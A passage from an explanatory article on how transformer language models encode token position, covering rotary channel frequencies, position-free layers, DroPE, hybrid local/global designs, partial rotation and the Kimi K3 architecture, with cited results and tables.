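The location of the dominant channel is better evidence for the objection. If heads used slow channels only to match content steadily across distances, training should favour the slowest ones. In Llama 2, the dominant channel is near number 54, although there are nine slower ones. It turns about 1.8 radians over the training length, compared with 0.47 for the slowest. As a result, a perfectly matching key would add A to the score at close range but subtract about a quarter of A at the far end of the text. The dominant channels in the other four models turn between about 0.7 and 3 radians over their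 training lengths. All five stay within half a turn, as Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie's frequency-matching rule requires for a channel that must keep the whole text in order.

This doesn't prove that heads use the change in angle. An average over all heads mixes heads that do different jobs, and the Qwen2.5 result shows that much slower channels can be essential for retrieval. *AdaRoPE* reports that heads with different functions need different ranges of frequencies, so the same slow channel might match content in one head and register distance in another. *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings through Frequency Entropy* is also evidence against a clean division. It found periodic patterns in Llama 4's layers with RoPE but not in its layers without RoPE, and the patterns occurred across the whole range of frequencies.

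The most direct check would be to compute the phase φ between the question's query and the right key in the slow channels of each retrieval head. A phase near zero would mean that the channel matches content and that rotation only weakens the match, while a phase near a quarter turn would mean that the channel's contribution depends mainly on distance.

Testing whether a model needs the slow rotation would require training two models on the same long texts, with the slow channels rotating in one and fixed in the other. Comparing released models would not isolate the effect, because those that rotate only part of each head also differ from fully rotary models in other ways. The test texts should be close to the training length, so that the slow channels rotate appreciably. Both models would have to retrieve single facts and identify which of two distant, unrelated events came later. Only the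 question should connect the events, because otherwise the model might record their order while processing the text.

If the model without rotation in its slow channels retrieved facts and their order as well as the model with it, the slow rotation would be unnecessary. If it retrieved the facts but confused their order, the slow channels would be carrying coarse distance as well as meaning. If it failed to retrieve the facts, removing the rotation would have weakened its ability to retrieve distant information.

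## Can some layers, or all of them, do without positions?

A head whose slow channels don't rotate can still use its fast ones to separate neighbouring tokens. Some designs go further and remove the position encoding from whole layers or the whole model. Without rotation, distance doesn't enter a head's score, so the head avoids both semantic reversal and angles that were absent from training. But the score no longer reflects token order either, so these designs work only if another part of the model supplies that information.

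### Counting with the causal mask

A model can work out each token's position from the causal mask alone. Suppose that every text begins with the same start token and one head in the first layer gives all tokens equal scores. The token at position i can attend to i tokens, including itself, so each gets a weight of 1/i. If the start token's value is 1 in some coordinate and every other token's value is 0, the head outputs 1/i in that coordinate, and later layers can recover i.

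Haviv and colleagues found in 2022 that language models trained without position encoding (NoPE) still learn positions. According to Gelberg and colleagues, Kazemnejad and colleagues proved in 2023 that the first layer of a NoPE transformer can reconstruct positions perfectly. Later layers can then imitate an absolute or a relative encoding.

In a real model, a count like this gets less precise as the text goes on, whereas language mostly needs precise distances near the current token. The values for positions i and i + 1 differ by about one part in i, and BFloat16 can't distinguish numbers that differ by much less than half a percent. Beyond a few hundred tokens, many neighbouring positions would get the same count.

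The count also depends on the start token. Gelberg and colleagues prove that if a text is one token repeated, with no start token, every NoPE head attends evenly and averages identical values. Each layer then produces the same output at every position, so the third copy is indistinguishable from the four-hundredth.

### Why order comes slowly in training

NoPE transformers can represent token order, but they predict text worse than RoPE transformers of the same size. Gelberg and colleagues trained half-billion-parameter models of both kinds on 16 billion tokens, and the NoPE model had higher loss throughout training. They examined learning speed as a possible explanation.

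They measure how strongly a head prefers certain positions with the quantity

A = (1/T) Σ c_ij α_ij,

where T is the length of the text, α_ij is the attention weight that token i gives token j, and the numbers c_ij describe a pattern of interest. For each token i, the c_ij add up to zero. To describe a previous-token head, for example, c is 1 for the previous token and slightly negative for the others. Even attention then gives A = 0, and a perfect previous-token head gives the largest possible value. The gradient of A limits how fast training can create the pattern.

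In a NoPE model, that gradient is zero on a text of identical tokens. Real texts contain different tokens, but their vectors start out as small random numbers and so lie close together. Nearly equal vectors produce nearly equal scores and therefore nearly uniform attention weights, and averaging with such weights can't push the vectors apart. Gelberg and colleagues prove that this near-uniformity persists through all the layers, which keeps A and its gradient small. A RoPE head has a usable gradient even on identical tokens because the rotation already makes its scores vary with distance.

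The theorem applies only when the initial vectors are close enough together. Many transformers rescale each vector to a standard length before attention, which would make small random vectors differ as much as large ones, so the theorem may describe real training only loosely. The measurements are better evidence. In untrained networks, the gradients towards current-token and previous-token heads were larger with RoPE than without it in every layer, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

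Long training doesn't seem to make up for NoPE's slow start. Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, trained models of one and eight billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and NoPE still ended with a higher loss. In one architecture, the NoPE model's loss suddenly jumped and never recovered, whatever the random seed. Normalising the queries and keys prevented the jumps, but NoPE's final loss was still higher.

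### DroPE

If rotation is most useful while a model is learning, a developer could remove it afterwards. Gelberg and colleagues call this method DroPE, for dropping positional embeddings. They trained a half-billion-parameter RoPE model on 14 billion tokens, removed the rotation from every layer, and trained for another 2 billion tokens at the original length. Its perplexity on short texts soon matched that of a RoPE model trained on all 16 billion tokens and was better than that of a model trained without positions from the start.

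They then tested these models at twice the training length, without training them on long texts. In the multi-query task, the model must retrieve the needles that belong to several keys. In the multi-key task, it must retrieve the needle of one key among several, and in the multi-value task, it must retrieve all the needles that share a key. Scores are success rates in percent over 500 trials.

| Model | Multi-query | Multi-key | Multi-value |
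|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with position interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| NoPE | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| RoPE in some layers, none in others (RNoPE-SWA) | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

DroPE did best on all three tasks, but it failed more than half the time on each, and the models were small and had little training. Its lead over NoPE was less than two points on the multi-value task, which could be chance, but it scored three times as high as NoPE on the multi-query task. Gelberg and colleagues think the multi-query task depends more on the model's general strength, which would explain why training with RoPE first helped so much. NTK-aware scaling is a fairer comparison than YaRN, and DroPE's lead over it was largest on the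 multi-key task.

The results for SmolLM, the 362-million-parameter model on which YaRN did no better than cropping, are more striking. DroPE found 74.92 percent of the needles at twice the training length, where only half of them would survive cropping. It must therefore have found many needles that lay further back than any distance in its training. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models miss distant facts mainly because they have practised too little at long range. If a head's score doesn't depend on distance, what it learns on short texts can carry over to longer ones, at least up to a point. (NoPE models have length failures of their own.)

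Part of SmolLM's gain may come from extra training. Gelberg and colleagues trained the DroPE version on 30 to 120 billion more tokens and normalised its queries and keys, but did neither for the YaRN version. The half-billion-parameter comparison doesn't have this problem, since all its models trained on the same number of tokens.

DroPE also helped Llama 2 7B after 20 billion tokens of retraining. Its average on three long-text tasks was 26.1 with DroPE, compared with 21.9 with NTK-aware scaling, 19.1 with YaRN and 20.0 for the unaltered model. Lu and colleagues' NTK-aware version of the same model needed only a billion tokens of training to work at 32K, but some of those tokens came in 32K sequences, whereas DroPE's retraining doesn't require long texts.

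### Local layers with RoPE, global layers without it

Another approach keeps RoPE only where distances are short. Three designs from 2025 (RNoPE-SWA, Nvidia's SWAN-GPT and Meta's Llama 4) alternate between local and global layers. Local layers use RoPE and each token attends only to nearby text, while global layers use no position encoding and each token can attend to the whole text.

In a local layer with a window of 128 tokens, no distance exceeds 127, however long the text is, so the rotations stay within the range covered in training and the slow channels still give a matching key a higher score. By Men and colleagues' formula, a matching key 100 tokens away in a head like Llama 2's keeps more than 40 percent of the average lead it has at distance zero. The global layers can match content across any distance without interference from rotation.

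Google's Gemma 3 divides its layers less sharply. It uses RoPE in both local and global layers, with a base of 10,000 in the local ones and one million in the global ones. The larger base gives the global heads more channels that barely rotate, but their fastest channel still rotates one radian per token and can disturb a comparison between distant keys.

Global layers without positions still need information about token order, and the mask doesn't seem to provide it. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWAN-GPT's developers trained probes, small models that predict a token's position from its vector. The probes succeeded in models made entirely of global NoPE layers but failed in models that also had local layers. Dawes and colleagues argue that the mixed models rely instead on relative position, which the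 local layers produce as a by-product.

Suppose, as is roughly true before training, that a local layer with window w gives each token the plain average of the last w values, and that the values are unrelated to one another. Two tokens d places apart then share w − d of the values in their averages, so the similarity of their outputs is

1 − d/w,

and zero once the windows no longer overlap. If a global layer averages everything before it instead, the token at position i and the one d places earlier have a similarity of about

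√((i − d + 1)/(i + 1)).

| Distance d | Window of 128, anywhere in the text | Global average, position 1,000 | Global average, position 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.9995 | 0.999995 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.995 | 0.99995 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.9995 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.995 |

Local layers give nearby tokens clearly more similar vectors than distant ones, and the difference doesn't shrink as the text grows. With global averaging, tokens 1 apart and 100 apart have almost equally similar vectors by position 100,000. A head in the global layer after the local ones can align its query and key matrices so that similar vectors get higher scores. It then favours recent tokens even though its formula has no position term.

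Dawes and colleagues tested this account in models of 120 and 350 million parameters that alternated local and global layers, with windows from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The local layers produced the similarity pattern even before training, and its shape stayed the same throughout sequences of 8,000 tokens. The global heads showed little preference for recent tokens at first but developed one early in training. Smaller windows gave a stronger similarity pattern and a lower loss, even though they also require less computation. When the researchers also removed RoPE from the local layers, models with large windows failed to train properly, so local mixing alone evidently supplied enough information about order only when the window was small.

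The signal has a short range, though. In the measurements of untrained layers, similarity fell across the window and was flat beyond it. Each local layer in a stack extends the range by at most one window, so twelve layers with windows of 128 tokens reach about 1,500 tokens at most. A global head can therefore use the signal to distinguish recent text from old text, but the signal barely helps it determine whether an event came 40,000 or 60,000 tokens ago. If the probe results are correct and absolute position is missing too, the model has to record the order of distant events in some other way.

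A mixed design isn't automatically better. In Gelberg and colleagues' table, RNoPE-SWA did worse than plain NoPE on all three tasks, although the difference on the multi-value task is tiny. The training length was only about a thousand tokens, so the window may not have been much shorter than the text, and the local layers would then have had little chance to specialise. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* also examines splitting each layer, so that some heads use a window or a linear memory and others use NoPE attention over the whole text.

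### Rotating part of each head

A head can also rotate only some of its coordinates, as p-RoPE does. According to Khan and colleagues, GPT-NeoX and Pythia rotated 25 percent of each head's coordinates, Microsoft's Phi-2 40 percent and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B 50 percent. The Llama models and most Qwen models rotated all of them, but Qwen3-Next rotated only 25 percent, which its developers said helped it handle longer texts.

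Few developers have published tests of this choice, so Khan and colleagues trained models that rotated from 0 to 100 percent of each head, on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. Rotating 10 percent or more of a head gave almost the same final loss as rotating all of it. Rotating only one channel (two coordinates) was about as bad as having no position encoding.

In the one-billion-parameter Llama models, which have 64 coordinates per head, 10 percent is about three channels. If the software spreads their frequencies over the usual range and the base is Llama 3's 500,000, these channels have fields of about 3, 250 and 20,000 tokens. One fine, one medium and one coarse measure of distance seem to be enough for ordinary prediction. A single channel at the usual top frequency can't order the words of a sentence. At 8,192 tokens, the 10 percent setting did slightly worse than the larger fractions,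 so longer texts may need a few more channels.

Khan and colleagues didn't test texts beyond the training length, so their results don't bear on the claim about Qwen3-Next. Wertheimer and colleagues' results count against that claim, since their model with half its channels un-rotated still collapsed at twice its training length. Partial rotation protects content matching in the un-rotated coordinates, but the rotated ones still reach angles that didn't occur in training.

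*DeepSeek-V4* describes models that combine partial rotation with coarse storage of distant text. Their heads have 512 coordinates, of which only the last 64 rotate. One kind of layer merges every 4 tokens into a single entry, and each query in the larger model, V4-Pro, attends to 1,024 selected entries. The other kind merges every 128 tokens and attends to all the resulting entries, about 7,800 for a text of a million tokens. Both kinds also attend to the last 128 tokens individually. This design keeps precise detail only for nearby text, and it also limits crowding.

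Because each entry in DeepSeek-V4 serves as both key and value, rotating it also rotates the content that the head copies. An entry c_j at position j would arrive turned by the angle ωj, which depends on absolute position. DeepSeek corrects this by turning the head's output back by ωi, where i is the position of the query:

R(−ωi) · Σ α_ij R(ωj) c_j = Σ α_ij R(ω(j − i)) c_j.

R(x) means a rotation by the angle x. After the correction, each copied entry is rotated by an angle that depends on its distance from the query. In ordinary RoPE, distance affects only how much a head copies from each token. Here, a later layer could in principle also compute the copied content's distance from its rotation.

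*AdaRoPE*, from July 2026, learns a separate frequency for every channel in every head, so a previous-token head could use only fast channels and a retrieval head only slow ones. It also learns how much to sharpen attention as the text grows. It beat strong baselines at several model sizes, both in ordinary prediction and on texts longer than those in training. Sharper attention helps on long texts by itself, so the learned frequencies can't be the only reason for the improvement there.

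Frequencies are also hard to learn from distant tokens. At distance r, a channel contributes A cos(ωr + φ), which changes with ω at the rate −A r sin(ωr + φ). At 10,000 tokens, this rate can be very large, and it changes sign whenever ω moves by about 0.0003. Training could push a fast channel's frequency back and forth many times for one useful step. Nearby tokens give a steadier signal, so the learned frequencies may suit short distances better than long ones.

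### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with no explicit position encoding in any layer. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, writes that it is the first frontier-level model built this way, as far as he knows, and that recent models more commonly use RoPE in local layers and NoPE in global ones. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's own report, lists a context window of a million tokens and ranks the model's overall performance behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

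SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a technical guide by a project that makes software for running language models, explains where the order comes from. Of the model's 93 layers, 24 use softmax attention over the whole text. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA, a linear attention whose memory doesn't grow with the text. Each KDA head keeps a table S of 128 by 128 numbers and updates it at every token:

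S_t = (I − β k kᵀ) Diag(α) S_(t−1) + β k vᵀ.

The operations in the first term apply from right to left. The head multiplies each row of the old table by a number α between 0 and 1, which shrinks the stored values. It then removes a fraction β of whatever the table holds under the current key k and, in the last term, writes the same fraction of the new value v in its place. The token's content determines α and β.

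Something written r tokens ago has faded r times, so its strength reflects its distance. If α were always 0.99, a row would keep 37 percent of its strength after 100 tokens and 0.004 percent after 1,000. At 0.9999 it would keep 90 percent after 1,000 tokens, but moving the write by one token would change its strength by only 0.01 percent. Rows that reach far are therefore insensitive to small shifts, much as slow rotary channels are. But fading never reverses, so a more distant write can't look like a nearer one, all else being equal.

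The table can also track changes without measuring distance. In SGLang's example, a text first says a person is in Beijing and later says they moved to Shanghai. A simpler linear attention would add the second city to the first and return a blend of the two. With β = 1, KDA replaces Beijing with Shanghai, so the table holds the latest value. The same replacement would also show whether a door ended up open or closed, which grouped positions can get wrong.

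Replacement works only if both sentences use nearly the same key. When two keys differ but aren't perpendicular, writing to one also changes what is read from the other, in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the keys. A table with 128 key coordinates allows at most 128 mutually perpendicular keys, so a head can't keep a separate record of every entity in a long text.

The 24 softmax layers can attend directly to the original tokens and get information about token order from the KDA layers below them. Dawes and colleagues found in their small models that KDA layers bias later NoPE heads toward recent tokens, as windowed layers do. Raschka notes that K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps the KDA layers but replaces the 24 softmax layers with sparse ones that select up to 2,048 tokens for each query.

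Other developers have chosen different combinations. Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model by Thinking Machines Lab, uses a relative-position bias and short convolutions, which mix each token with a few neighbours. GLM-5.3-Flash combines KDA layers with sparse attention.

### Why scores can't credit the position scheme

Kimi K3's scores show that a very capable model can work without explicit positions, but not that removing them helped. Rizwan and colleagues chose not to compare released models because such models differ in data, size and training budget as well as in mechanism. They point out that Kimi K3's predecessor used softmax attention in every layer. Kimi K3 changed the attention mechanism, the connections between layers and the position scheme together, and Moonshot reports benchmark scores rather than measurements of attention.

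Models that handle position differently also reach similar lengths. A.X K2 uses RoPE with a larger base and YaRN, DeepSeek-V4 rotates an eighth of each head, and Kimi K3 uses no rotation. All three retrieve from or accept inputs of at least 256,000 tokens. DeepSeek raised its training length in steps from 4K to a million tokens and made a special effort to collect long documents, so the slow channels in its rotated coordinates were trained on nearly every distance the model now meets. A.X K2, DeepSeek-V4 and K3.1 Pro also limit how many tokens or entries each query can attend to. Any of these choices could matter more than the rotation.

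A needle test requires a model to match content regardless of distance, which a head without rotation does naturally. High needle scores for NoPE and DroPE are therefore expected, but they don't show how well these models track token order.

### Tests that depend on order

The clearest evidence that removing positions hurts performance comes from small models. NoPE usually did worse than ordinary RoPE on Jerad and colleagues' rule about the preceding symbol, and Shimizu and colleagues' NoPE model correctly copied few strings longer than its training length. To copy a string with repeated symbols, a model has to track which occurrence it has reached, and content alone doesn't distinguish one occurrence from another.

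DroPE seems to preserve order at short range. It matches RoPE's perplexity, which a model could hardly do if it confused "the auditor paid the bank" with "the bank paid the auditor." On a code-completion task with long inputs, the SmolLM version scored 18.6, compared with 11.5 for the best rescaling method, and code rarely works with its words in the wrong order. But neither code completion nor the needle tasks require a model to compare the positions of two distant events.

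Gelberg and colleagues' half-billion-parameter models would suit such a comparison because the RoPE and DroPE versions share their first 14 billion tokens of training and end with the same perplexity. A researcher could give both models a log that fits within the training length, then ask what a certain entry contained or which of two unrelated entries came later. If the DroPE model did worse only on the second question, it would have lost information about order despite matching the RoPE model's perplexity.

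### Do many heads and layers escape the limits of one?

Du and colleagues report that having many heads and layers doesn't overcome the limits they proved for RoPE. The success of mixed designs is consistent with those limits, because the proofs concern rotation over ever longer distances. In a local layer the distance never exceeds the window, and a global NoPE layer doesn't rotate anything. Their conclusion that long-context models may need new ways to encode order fits what Moonshot and others have built.

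Dividing the work between local and global layers recovers one ability that a single rotary head lacks at long range. In a list of names, a local layer can record which name came before each one, as the first head of an induction pair does. A global head can then use that record from any distance without positional noise. A model with RoPE in every layer can do the same, but rotation can disturb the later lookup.

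The division between local and global layers doesn't help when the relevant tokens are far from each other as well as from the question, and nothing linked them as the model processed the text. The local layers' windows never contain both tokens, and the global layers can compare the tokens' content but hardly their positions. A fading memory may preserve some rough information about which came first. For such questions, a mixed model still faces the trade-off between precision and reach. It gives up long-range order for reliable retrieval, which is worthwhile if such questions are rare.
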